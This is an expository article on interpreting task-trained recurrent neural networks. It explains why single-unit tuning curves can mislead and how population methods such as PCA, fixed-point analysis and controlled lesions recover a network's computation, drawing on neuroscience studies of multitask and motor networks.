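# Interpreting a trained recurrent network: why single-unit tuning misleads and what population PCA recovers

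## Units, states, outputs and principal components

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units send their activity back to one another, so the network's activity at any moment depends partly on its activity just before. This feedback suits it to tasks that unfold in time, such as remembering a signal across a delay, adding up evidence or producing a rhythm. Engineers have used recurrent networks on speech and text. Neuroscientists train them on the same tasks they give laboratory animals and compare the results with brain recordings. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) explains this practice.

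A successfully trained network does its task, but training doesn't explain how. Researchers commonly look for an explanation in two ways. They can examine each unit separately and note what it responds to, or they can treat the activities of all the units as one moving point and look for the few directions in which that point mostly moves. They usually find those directions with principal component analysis (PCA).

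### The network and its readout

Most of the work uses some version of this equation:

$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = -\mathbf{x} + W\mathbf{r} + B\mathbf{u} + \text{noise}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \tanh(\mathbf{x})$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ has one entry per unit, roughly the counterpart of a neuron's voltage. The function tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, giving $\mathbf{r}$, the output that units pass to one another. From here on, "activity" means $\mathbf{r}$. The matrix $W$ holds the connections between units. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how strongly unit $j$ pushes unit $i$ up (if positive) or down (if negative). External inputs $\mathbf{u}$, such as a stimulus, arrive through the weights in $B$. The noise term adds a new random input to each unit at each moment.

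The remaining parts of the equation, $-\mathbf{x}$ and the time constant $\tau$, make a unit's state decay. Without input, $\mathbf{x}$ shrinks to about 37% of its value in one $\tau$. Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, set $\tau$ to 10 milliseconds, yet their networks of 1,000 units could produce sine waves with periods as long as 8 seconds. A single unit's state decays too quickly to produce such slow activity, so it has to come from the connections between units.

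Details vary from paper to paper, but the differences matter little for what follows. The 90 networks in *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) have time constants of 20, 40 or 200 milliseconds, and noise with a standard deviation ranging from 0 to 0.10. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) adds a constant offset to each unit. Yang and Wang apply the squashing function to the summed input instead, so that $\mathbf{r}$ itself follows the differential equation.

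The network's output is a weighted sum of its activities, the readout:

$$z = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_N r_N$$

A network can have several readouts, each with its own weights. Sussillo and Abbott trained a network with 95 readouts, one for each joint angle of a walking and running human figure. They warn that a linear readout is only a stand-in for whatever complicated processes turn brain activity into movement.

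### What training settles and what it leaves open

The weights start out random. In gradient descent, a program runs the network and measures the average squared difference between $z$ and the target output. For every weight, it then computes whether a small increase would raise or lower this error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A connection acts at every time step and its effects carry forward, so the program must unroll the run into a long stack of layers, one per time step, and trace the error backward through them. This method, called backpropagation through time, was historically hard to use over long stretches because the traced signal passes repeatedly through the same matrix and tends to explode or die away.

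FORCE learning, which Sussillo and Abbott introduced, takes another route. The name stands for "first-order reduced and controlled error". In the simplest version the internal connections keep their random values, only the readout weights $\mathbf{w}$ change, and a feedback loop carries the output back into the network. Before training, the activity is chaotic. A badly wrong output travelling round the loop would throw everything off, so the algorithm corrects $\mathbf{w}$ strongly and often enough that the output stays close to the target from the first correction onward. Each correction has the form

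$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}} - e\,P\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $e$ is the current error and $P$ is a matrix, updated along the way, that sets how large a step to take in each direction. What declines over the course of training is mainly the amount of correction that the output needs. When it needs none, the weights can stay where they are. A network learning a triangle wave got there in four cycles of the wave. The same rule also works on the internal connections.

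Both procedures evaluate the network by its output. *full-FORCE* (2017) notes that this makes training difficult because nobody supplies targets for the interior units. The consequence for interpretation is just as serious because, as Sussillo and Barak observe in *Opening the Black Box*, training specifies which function the network should perform but not how. With 1,000 units and one output, the readout equation places only one constraint on the 1,000 entries of $\mathbf{r}$ at each moment. Adding to $\mathbf{r}$ any pattern whose weighted sum under $\mathbf{w}$ is zero leaves $z$ unchanged. The connections must still be able to generate the activity, but there are a million of them to adjust.

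Two networks can produce the same correct output through very different unit activity. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, remove the tanh and train networks to receive a pulse and output its size after a delay. In one solution, the network holds the pulse in a single, slowly fading activity pattern that lies along the readout direction throughout. In another, the pulse passes through a sequence of briefly active patterns and reaches the readout direction only when the output is due. Single-unit recordings would show sustained activity in the first network and could show a sequence of short bursts in the second. Gradient descent from small starting weights produces the sustained solution. The sequential solution appears when the optimisation penalises total activity instead.

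Networks can solve the same task in different ways, but ordinary training does not sample those solutions evenly. In an earlier paper, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks, from different random starts and four scales of starting weights, to add up one of two input streams while ignoring the other. All 40 settled on essentially the same solution. A different one, built on oscillations, appeared only when the training objective penalised resemblance to an earlier network. Agreement between networks was measured by how well a linear mixture of one network's units predicts the activity of another's. That measure ignores which unit does what, so the individual units may differ even though the populations match, and the result does not support unit-by-unit description.

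In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. They stopped training at a common error level for each task so that the networks performed about equally well. On harder tasks, activity evolved over time more similarly across networks, but the connection weights differed more, even after units were matched as closely as possible between networks. This evidence is indirect because it concerns weights rather than what units respond to, but it suggests that the motion of the whole population is more reproducible across networks than the tuning of single units.

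### Tuning, conditions and trials

The vocabulary for describing single units comes from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex fire at a rate that depends on the position and orientation of an edge in view. Such a neuron's firing rate, plotted against orientation, forms a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the neuron's preferred angle. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define a tuning curve as the average response of a neuron as a function of some property of the stimulus. The definition also applies to artificial units, and the property can also be a choice or a position. If the curve is flat, the unit is not tuned to that property.

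In an example from Yang and Wang, a network receives a noisy stream of evidence for option A over option B and, when the stream ends, must output +1 if the evidence favoured A on average and −1 if it favoured B. A condition is one setting of the inputs, such as weak evidence for A, and a trial is one run of the network under that setting. Trials of the same condition differ because the noise differs. To get a unit's tuning to evidence strength, a researcher runs many trials of each condition, averages the unit's activity within each condition, and plots the averages against strength.

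A tuning curve is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the network's output depends on that unit. To test this, the researcher can lesion the unit, which in an artificial network means holding its activity at zero and observing the effect on the output. A fixed point is a state in which, for a constant input, the right-hand side of the network equation is zero, so the state doesn't change. Networks often store memories at stable fixed points, to which the activity returns after a small disturbance.

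Early learning rules for artificial networks took inspiration from the brain, and researchers now apply to these networks the same tuning curves, lesions and PCA that they apply to recorded neurons. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) stresses that artificial networks have a great advantage because researchers can inspect every unit and weight under any condition, alter them, and run the network again. In an animal, experimenters record only a sample of neurons, so when an analysis fails, they can suspect an input from a region they did not record. An artificial network has no unrecorded regions, so if the analysis still gives no satisfying explanation, Lindsay argues, the method of analysis may be at fault.

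### The cloud of states

In a network with three units, the activities at any moment are three numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. That point is the network's state. With $N$ units, the space has $N$ dimensions, one axis per unit. We can't picture this space when $N$ is greater than three, but distances and directions work the same way. The state traces a path as the network runs, and plotting the state at every time step of every trial produces a cloud of points.

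The cloud is rarely round. Suppose that with three units it looks like a flattened cigar. The first principal component is the direction in which the dots have the greatest variance, which is along the cigar's length. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, which is across the cigar's width. The third is at right angles to both and runs through the cigar's thickness. PCA finds these axes for a cloud in any number of dimensions and ranks them by variance.

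Each axis is a list of weights, one per unit, known as its loading vector. Projecting the state onto one axis over time gives a single time course, the temporal principal component. If the cloud of states is long in a few directions and thin in the rest, a few of these time courses can replace hundreds of unit traces with little loss. The acceptable loss is a matter of choice, but according to Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, a common rule is to keep enough components to account for 80% of the variance. In one of Sussillo and Abbott's networks, with 1,000 units trained to produce a sum of four sine waves, the first eight components were enough to reconstruct the output accurately.

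The readout is also a weighted sum with one weight per unit, so $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction in state space, and the output is the state's position along it, up to a scale factor. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ to produce the target, whereas PCA chooses its axes by variance alone, without using the output.

PCA also uses only straight axes, so it can need more components than there are variables. If one unit's activity is the cosine of an angle and another's is its sine, the state traces a circle as the angle makes a full turn. The circle needs two axes even though only one variable is changing. In a larger population with narrow tuning curves, a single angle traces a loop that bends through many more dimensions, and PCA needs correspondingly more components to cover it.

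### Two descriptions of one network

Rotating the circle by 45 degrees about its centre changes the angle each unit prefers, and therefore its tuning curve. The shape of the circle and the distances between its points stay the same. More generally, according to Kriegeskorte and Wei, the tuning of the units determines the shape that the states form, but many sets of tuning curves give the same shape.

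A researcher who lists the units' tuning asks what each unit's activity depends on. Kriegeskorte and Wei regard tuning as a useful first description of what neurons encode, but they object to treating a tuning curve as a mechanism. A researcher who plots the path of the state through a few directions asks how the activity gets from the input to the output over time. The two approaches conflict when someone offers either one as the explanation of how the network does its task.

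How much the list explains depends on whether single units are natural parts of the computation. If each unit had its own function, the important directions in state space would run along the unit axes, and the list would come close to an explanation. If the functions are spread over overlapping groups of units, as Jazayeri and Ostojic point out, those directions do not line up with the axes, and each entry in the list describes parts of several functions. In a network without the tanh, the choice of axes is arbitrary, because rotating the state space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged. The tanh breaks that symmetry by acting on each unit separately, so there is some reason to expect units to matter in the networks people train, though how much they matter is an empirical question.

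Sussillo and Abbott favored describing the population over single units. Except in their simplest examples, single-unit activity bore little relation to the output, and they suggested that trying to link single-neuron responses to movements "may thus be misguided". This weak relation is partly due to their design, since the main network keeps its random connections throughout in two of their three architectures. The path description can also mislead, because a direction with a great deal of variance may have little effect on the output. In Qian and Pehlevan's relay networks, for example, the activity patterns with the most variance during the delay are not the ones where a small perturbation would most change the answer.

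## How one unit's tuning changes with the task

A tuning curve describes a unit under the conditions in which it was measured. If the network performs more than one task, a researcher can measure the unit's tuning to the same stimuli in each task. The curves often differ, and a network of two units is enough to show why.

### Two units that swap roles

Suppose the stimulus $s$ lies between −1 and 1 and the network has to report it. A second input, the task signal $c$, is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. The two units and the readout are

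$$r_1 = \max(0,\; s + 2c - 1), \qquad r_2 = \max(0,\; s - 2c - 1), \qquad z = r_1 + r_2 - 1.$$

Many networks use the "rectified linear" function max(0, ·) in place of tanh. It returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tasks here require the same output and the units have no feedback.

In task +1, unit 1 receives $s + 1$, which is never negative, so its activity equals $s + 1$. Unit 2 receives $s - 3$, which never rises above −2, so it stays silent. In task −1, the two units swap inputs.

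| Task | Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who studied only task +1 would call unit 1 the stimulus unit and unit 2 irrelevant, while one who studied only task −1 would say the opposite. Neither made a measurement error, and more trials would not resolve the disagreement. Lesions would seem to confirm both researchers' labels, since silencing unit 1 freezes the output at −1 in task +1 and does nothing in task −1. The labels conflict because they leave out the task. The sum $r_1 + r_2$ tracks the stimulus in both tasks, and PCA of the two tasks together also picks out this direction.

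The tuning changes because the task signal moves each unit to a different part of its nonlinearity. Write a unit's activity as $r = f(as + bc + d)$, where $a$ and $b$ are input weights and $d$ is a constant. The slope of its tuning curve is

$$\frac{dr}{ds} = a\, f'(as + bc + d).$$

If $f$ were a straight line, $f'$ would be constant, and switching tasks would only shift the tuning curve up or down. With the rectified linear function, the slope is $a$ when the unit's input is positive and zero when it is negative, so the task signal can switch the tuning off completely. With tanh, the slope changes gradually. It is $a(1 - r^2)$, so if the task signal raises a unit's activity to 0.9, the slope falls to 19% of its value at zero activity.

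For these functions $f'$ is never negative, so a task signal that arrives this way can weaken a unit's tuning but can't reverse it. To reverse the tuning, the signal must pass through at least one other unit first. For example, the activity of a third unit with $r_3 = \tanh(r_1 - r_2)$ rises with the stimulus in task +1, where it equals $\tanh(s + 1)$, and falls with the stimulus in task −1, where it equals $-\tanh(s + 1)$. Averaging over equal numbers of trials from the two tasks would give zero at every stimulus value, so unit 3 would appear to have no tuning. Nearly every unit in a recurrent network receives input from other units, so such reversals can occur in many units.

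### Mixed selectivity is not the same as task-dependent tuning

Because $c$ takes only two values, the two activities can also be written without the max:

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + s + c + sc), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + s - c - sc).$$

Each unit depends on the stimulus, on the task and on their product. Neuroscientists call tuning to several task variables at once mixed selectivity. A unit can have mixed selectivity without its stimulus tuning changing between tasks. For example, a unit with activity $s + c$ has a slope of 1 with respect to the stimulus in both tasks. Only the product term $sc$ makes the slope depend on the task. The terms in $c$ and $sc$ cancel in the sum $r_1 + r_2$ and leave $1 + s$, so the output can respond to the stimulus in the same way in both tasks even though each unit's tuning changes.

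A practical test is therefore to record the unit in both tasks, fit its activity as a weighted sum of $s$, $c$ and $sc$, and look at the weight on $sc$. Data from one task are not enough to estimate that weight, because $c$ is constant within a task. In task +1 alone, unit 1 appears to follow $1 + s$, and we cannot tell from the data that half of the weight of 1 on $s$ belongs to $sc$.

Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016), in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that mixed selectivity also arises readily in recurrent networks with random connections. A random weight is almost never exactly zero, so each unit receives a little of every input, and feedback adds traces of earlier inputs. Finding mixed units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training required them.

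### Rotating a linear network

The two-unit example shows one network changing its tuning between tasks. A separate argument shows that two networks can perform exactly the same computation with different tuning, even in a single task. It is cleanest when the network has no nonlinearity, so that activity and state are the same thing:

$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = -\mathbf{x} + W\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{u}, \qquad z = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

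Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^TQ$ is the identity. Multiplying by $Q$ rotates the state space, possibly with a reflection, and leaves all lengths and angles as they were. Now define a new state $\mathbf{x}' = Q\mathbf{x}$ and multiply the network equation by $Q$. Since $\mathbf{x} = Q^T\mathbf{x}'$, the result is

$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{x}'}{dt} = -\mathbf{x}' + (QWQ^T)\,\mathbf{x}' + (QB)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

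This is again a linear network, with connections $QWQ^T$ and input weights $QB$. Give it the readout $Q\mathbf{w}$, and its output is

$$(Q\mathbf{w}) \cdot \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{w}^T Q^T Q\, \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = z.$$

If both networks start from matching states, they produce the same output for every input at every moment. But their units respond differently, because the activity of unit $i$ in the new network is a mixture of the old network's activities, $x'_i = Q_{i1}x_1 + Q_{i2}x_2 + \dots + Q_{iN}x_N$.

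In a simple example, unit 1 of a network carries the stimulus $s$, unit 2 carries the task signal $c$, and the readout uses only unit 1. Rotating the activities by 45 degrees turns them into $(s - c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and the new readout weights both units equally. A researcher would find a stimulus unit and a task unit in the original network but only mixed selectivity in the rotated one, although no experiment limited to inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. Rotations of a 1,000-unit network have 499,500 adjustable angles.

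The rotation preserves the shape of the cloud of states. The principal components rotate with the cloud, so a loading vector $\mathbf{v}$ becomes $Q\mathbf{v}$, and the time course $(Q\mathbf{v}) \cdot (Q\mathbf{x})$ equals the old one, $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}$. This is an advantage of the population description, but the argument is limited because it compares two networks rather than two tasks. In a linear network with an additive task signal, the slope of each unit's tuning to the stimulus stays the same when the task changes. The switching in the two-unit example therefore needs the nonlinearity, which also invalidates the rotation argument.

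### How the nonlinearity singles out the units

With the nonlinearity restored, units pass $f(\mathbf{x})$ to one another, with $f$ acting on each unit separately. After the rotation, the equation contains $Q f(Q^T\mathbf{x}')$ where a network of the same kind would contain $f(\mathbf{x}')$. For the rectified linear function, the two agree at every state only if $Q$ just reorders the units. For tanh, $Q$ may also flip the sign of some units, because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. Any other rotation gives a system that still produces the right output but is no longer a network of units that each apply $f$ to their own input. In the two-unit example, a 45-degree rotation makes the first activity $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is negative for most of task −1, whereas a rectified unit's activity cannot be negative.

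How strongly the nonlinearity singles out the unit axes depends on its shape and the size of its inputs. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line. It falls short of the line by 0.3% at an input of 0.1 and by about 8% at 0.5, so a tanh network with weak activity has almost as much freedom in its choice of axes as a linear one.

Activation functions that never go negative constrain the network more than tanh does. Suppose two computations would interfere with each other unless their activity patterns $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}'$ were at right angles, meaning that the sum $r_1r'_1 + r_2r'_2 + \dots$ is zero. If no activity is negative, no product in the sum is negative, so every product must be zero and no unit can be active in both patterns. With tanh, the patterns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are at right angles even though both units are active in both. One would therefore expect separate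 computations to settle on separate units in networks whose activity is never negative, but not necessarily in tanh networks.

Even in a nonlinear network, more than one set of variables can describe the same computation. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) study tanh networks whose computation runs through a few latent variables, each a weighted sum of unit activities. Any invertible linear mixture of these variables describes the computation equally well. The work was motivated by representational drift, in which neurons in an animal can gradually change what they respond to while behaviour stays the same. When the researchers simulated drift in trained networks, the motion of the latent variables could stay stable even after almost all the units had changed their coding.

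### Twenty tasks in one network

Researchers can measure whether different units in a trained network do different jobs. Yang and colleagues did so in 2019 with networks trained on 20 tasks at once. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used the same design to ask what the units were doing.

The tasks of Yang and colleagues resemble ones that neuroscientists give to monkeys. In the Go task the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it responds in the opposite direction. In decision tasks it sees two stimuli and responds in the direction of the stronger one. In the context-dependent versions, each stimulus appears in two modalities, comparable to motion and colour, and the network must ignore one of them. Other tasks include a delay or require the network to judge whether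 two stimuli match. The main network had 256 units with the softplus function, $f(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$, a smooth version of max(0, x). It also had twenty rule inputs, each specifying one task. A rule input stays on throughout the trial and adds a constant to each unit's input, as the term $2c$ does in the two-unit example.

To compare units across such different tasks, Yang and colleagues defined the task variance of unit $i$ in task $A$:

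$$\text{TV}_i(A) = \big\langle\, [\,r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'}\,]^2 \,\big\rangle_{j,t}$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ in stimulus condition $j$, and the angle brackets denote averages. The calculation takes the variance across conditions at each moment and averages it over time, with the network's internal noise switched off. A unit scores high if its activity depends on the stimulus during that task, whatever form the dependence takes. A unit that responds only to the rule or to the passage of time scores zero.

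Each unit then has 20 scores, and Yang and colleagues grouped units with similar patterns of scores. In their example network they found about 15 clusters. One served the Anti tasks, and two others served decisions in the first and the second modality. Lesions of whole clusters impaired matching sets of tasks. For any pair of tasks, the fractional task variance gives a finer picture:

$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\text{TV}_i(A) - \text{TV}_i(B)}{\text{TV}_i(A) + \text{TV}_i(B)}$$

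A value near +1 means that the unit is sensitive to the stimulus almost only in task $A$, and a value near −1 almost only in task $B$. Units 1 and 2 of the switching example score exactly +1 and −1. In the trained network, most units fell into three groups for the two context-dependent decision tasks, with values near +1, near −1 and near zero. Units in the group for the first modality went silent in the other task because that task's rule input reached them through strong negative weights. Training therefore produced the same mechanism that was built into the switching example, a constant input that pushes a unit below its threshold.

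These groups were enough to explain how the network worked. The two specialised groups each excited themselves and inhibited each other, and both fed the shared group, which was critical for the decision. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the individual units were special. They multiplied the network's activity by a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves everything that a state-space analysis would find, and recomputed the fractional task variances. The new distributions clearly differed from the originals. If the unit axes had been arbitrary, as in a linear network, the rotation should not have changed the distributions. The units are therefore not interchangeable, and an account that ignored them would miss real structure in the network.

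Still, a unit can belong to a cluster without having a fixed tuning curve, because task variance discards the sign and shape of the tuning. Unit 3 of the toy example reverses its tuning between tasks, but its task variance is the same in both, so its fractional task variance is zero, as it would be if its tuning had not changed. Units within one cluster of the trained network can likewise prefer different stimulus directions. The clusters show in which tasks a unit carries information about the stimulus, but not what that information is.

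### When clusters appear

Clusters do not appear in every network. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks that covered every combination of four nonlinearities, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights and several strengths of penalty on weights and activity. The nonlinearity had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or rectified linear units developed more than five clusters. With tanh or a rectified tanh (tanh with its negative part set to zero), about 80% had two, the smallest number the clustering method allowed. This comparison is imperfect because no plain recurrent network with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks. The tanh and rectified tanh networks that succeeded used gated units, which control how quickly their own activity updates.

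How much a unit takes part in each of two tasks depends on the network's training history as well as on the tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on tasks one after another, with a method that protects the connections important for earlier tasks, most units took part about equally in both context-dependent tasks, and the specialised groups shrank to minor peaks in the distribution.

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 similar tasks. They divided each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and computed every unit's variance across stimuli in each period. Sorting the results revealed blocks of units that were active in periods with similar computational demands, even across different tasks. One group of units varied with the stimulus when the network had to respond as soon as the stimulus arrived, and a different group did so when it responded from memory.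 A researcher who measured a unit's directional tuning during the response would therefore get different results in these two kinds of task, even though both end with a response in some direction.

These periods share what Driscoll and colleagues call a dynamical motif, a pattern of motion around a set of fixed points that carries out one piece of computation. For tasks that require memory of a direction, the motif is a ring of fixed points, with one location per direction. For tasks that require memory of a category, it is a pair of fixed points, one per category. To test whether two tasks use the same ring, the researchers blended one task's rule input into the other's in small steps and located the fixed points at each step. For related tasks, the ring moved smoothly through state space without breaking up. For two tasks with different demands, a delayed Anti response and an immediate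 response toward the stimulus, the relevant fixed point jumped abruptly. A smooth path is good evidence that two tasks share a motif, but a jump is weaker evidence that they don't, because another way of blending the inputs might have avoided it.

Networks still shared motifs when Driscoll and colleagues made them nearly ten times larger and trained them without noise, which suggests that the sharing isn't just a way to save units. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on 14 tasks and froze its connections. The network then learned a fifteenth, a memory task with an Anti response, when they adjusted only the weights of a new rule input. Those weights add a constant to each unit's input, which was enough to recombine existing motifs for the new task and give the units their tuning in that task.

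Driscoll and colleagues also compared 48 network designs, with three networks of each. Networks with non-negative units were sparse, with many units nearly inactive in any given task period, but tanh networks were not. They argue that motifs that could interfere with each other must occupy orthogonal directions, and that non-negative units combined with a penalty on activity favour aligning those directions with the unit axes, consistent with the argument about products above. The tanh networks grouped the task periods in much the same way, so Driscoll and colleagues think they had the clusters too, but along directions other than the unit axes.

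*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) scores how cleanly a network separates the Anti task from a simple decision task. In a tanh network, the best assignment of whole units to the two tasks scored only 0.08. Allowing a rotation of the axes raised the score to 0.37, and allowing any linear change of axes raised it to 0.47. The tanh network therefore had a division of labour that examining its units one by one would have missed. In softplus networks, the separation was visible in single units too.

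The difference is better established than its cause. Non-negativity can't fully explain it, because rectified tanh units are also non-negative and still produced few clusters in the sweep by Yang and colleagues. Softplus and rectified linear units stand apart in that sweep because their activity has no upper limit. But the gated architecture of the saturating networks may also have contributed, and counting clusters is a different measurement from counting nearly inactive units. When interpreting a particular network, it is safest to test for clusters before relying on them.

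### Choosing by motion or by colour

The best-known example of mixed selectivity in a context-dependent task comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), in which two monkeys viewed a cloud of coloured, moving dots. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. The stimuli were the same in both contexts, so any change in how neurons responded to them had to come from the task. The team analysed 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 recordings that combined several neurons, from in and around the frontal eye field, a region involved in choosing eye movements.

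Many neurons responded to several variables at once, including the upcoming choice, the motion, the colour and the context. Some responded to only one, but they formed no separate group and lay on a continuum with all the possible mixtures. When Yang and colleagues applied their fractional task variance to these recordings, they found one broad hump instead of the three groups of their main network. The monkeys' neurons looked more like the networks trained on one task after another.

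Across the population as a whole, the mixture was orderly. Mante and colleagues reduced the activity to its first 12 principal components, then used regression to find one direction each for choice, motion, colour and context. In the monkey with the clearer results, the choice, motion and colour directions stayed largely the same in both contexts. Motion moved the population state along the motion direction almost as far when it was irrelevant as when it was relevant. Strong irrelevant motion moved it further than moderate relevant motion did, though only relevant motion had much effect on the animal's choice. The motion results were similar in the other monkey, but the colour signal was weak along its own direction and looked much like the choice signal, so the researchers could not determine how that animal selected colour.

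Unlike units 1 and 2, the monkeys' neurons had motion tuning that depended only weakly on the task, although mixed selectivity was widespread. If they had behaved like those two units, the direction that represented motion would have changed with the context. Mante and colleagues found little support for models of that kind. The task instead changed whether the motion signal affected the choice, which a tuning curve for motion cannot show.

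Regression on the known task variables separated choice, motion, colour and context, which PCA alone did not do. Each of the four directions drew on several principal components, so a single component mixed the variables just as single neurons did.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the same problem, specifying only what it should output. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, so its mechanism is a plausible one for the brain, though not necessarily the only one. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to prefrontal activity from monkeys that integrated evidence according to context. Models in which the context changed the interactions within the population fitted as well as models in which those interactions stayed the same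 and the context slightly altered the inputs.

### Tuning that shifts within a single movement

A unit's tuning can change even when the task does not. For decades, researchers described each neuron in motor cortex by its preferred direction, the reach direction for which it fires most. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) asked whether such tuning would appear in a network without being built in. They trained a network of 200 units to produce reaches in 13 directions. The inputs were a hold signal and the sine and cosine of the target angle, and the readouts were the hand's horizontal and vertical velocity. After training, the output error was below 0.1% of the variance of the target signal.

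A standard model, in which a unit's activity follows the cosine of the angle between the reach and the unit's preferred direction, explained 63% of the variance in movement activity on average, much as it does for recorded neurons. But the preferred directions changed during the task. They were fairly stable while the network waited with the target known, then changed rapidly once the signal to move arrived. Some units reversed their preference between waiting and moving. As the movement went on, a unit's tuning resembled its tuning at the start less and less, and recordings from monkey motor cortex showed the same decline.

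Elementary trigonometry accounts for a good part of this. At any moment, a unit that receives some amount $a$ of the sine input and some amount $b$ of the cosine input has the total

$$a \sin\theta + b \cos\theta = R \cos(\theta - \theta_0), \qquad R = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}, \qquad \tan\theta_0 = a/b.$$

Any such mixture is a cosine curve with some preferred direction $\theta_0$. Units in this network would therefore show roughly cosine tuning almost regardless of their trained weights, apart from distortion from the nonlinearity. As activity circulates through the network, the amounts $a$ and $b$ that reach a given unit change, and its preferred direction changes with them. The way the experimenters coded the target thus helped produce the tuning. This weakens the result as evidence that any network that learned to reach would develop such tuning, but it strengthens the warning about single-unit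 tuning, because a good cosine fit has little to do with how a network generates movement.

Michaels and colleagues found that the model missed the shifts in preferred direction and the moments when a unit fell silent, even for units where it explained more than 80% of the variance. The fits also assigned each unit its own time lag between activity and movement. These lags varied widely, as they do for real neurons, although the network contained no such fixed delays. *Embodied sensorimotor control* reviews work on motor cortex and describes the same difficulty in recorded neurons, whose tuning to movement and time is so varied that it is hard to define what even a single neuron computes.

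The tuning was still useful for prediction. Michaels and colleagues computed a population vector, in which every unit contributes an arrow along its preferred direction with a length set by its activity. The sum of the arrows pointed close to the true direction of movement, and adding up these sums over time traced out the reach. Because the vector combines all the units, errors about individual units can average out as long as the preferred directions are spread around the circle. Engineers have used this kind of decoding to build prosthetic devices for paralysed patients, and it doesn't depend on any single unit keeping its assigned preferred direction.

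## Testing whether a tuned unit matters to the output

Tuning is only a correlation, so testing whether the output depends on a tuned unit requires lesioning that unit. The result is easy to misread without the right comparisons.

### How to run a lesion

A researcher can silence one unit or a group of units with similar tuning, then run the network again with the same weights, inputs and noise. The researcher doesn't retrain the network, because the remaining units could then learn to take over the lost function. If $E_k$ is the output error on task $k$, the effect of silencing a group $G$ is

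$$\Delta E_k(G) = E_k(G \text{ silenced}) - E_k(\text{intact}).$$

This number means little by itself, since silencing any 20 units may do some damage. The researcher therefore silences many random groups of the same size and counts how often they do as much damage as $G$. The random groups should also match $G$ in mean activity, because silencing a very active unit removes a steady input to the other units, whatever that unit's tuning. If the tuned units are also the most active ones, a researcher who skips this matching can mistake an effect of activity for an effect of tuning.

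The experimenter should then test the same lesion on every task the network performs, because the pattern of impairment across tasks is often more informative than the size of any one drop in performance. The clusters in Yang and colleagues' 20-task network are convincing partly because silencing each one impaired a matching set of tasks. If silencing a group impairs every task, the group may only be keeping the other units in their working range.

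### Hidden roles and unnatural states

Suppose two units both carry the evidence $s$, the readout is $z = \tfrac{1}{2}r_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}r_2$, and the network chooses option A when $z$ is positive. Silencing either unit halves $z$ but doesn't change its sign, so every choice stays correct. Silencing both sets $z$ to zero, which leaves the network no basis for choosing. A researcher who silenced one unit at a time and counted correct choices would conclude that neither matters. Measuring $z$ would reveal the drop in this example, but not in a network whose feedback pulls the output back to +1 or −1.

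Silencing groups of units gets around this redundancy, but there are too many groups to test them all. A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten, so the researcher needs a reason to choose a group, such as shared tuning or strong mutual connections.

Lesions can also exaggerate a unit's role. Let $s$ lie between −1 and 1, and take

$$r_1 = 1, \qquad r_2 = \max(0,\; s + r_1), \qquad z = r_2 - 1.$$

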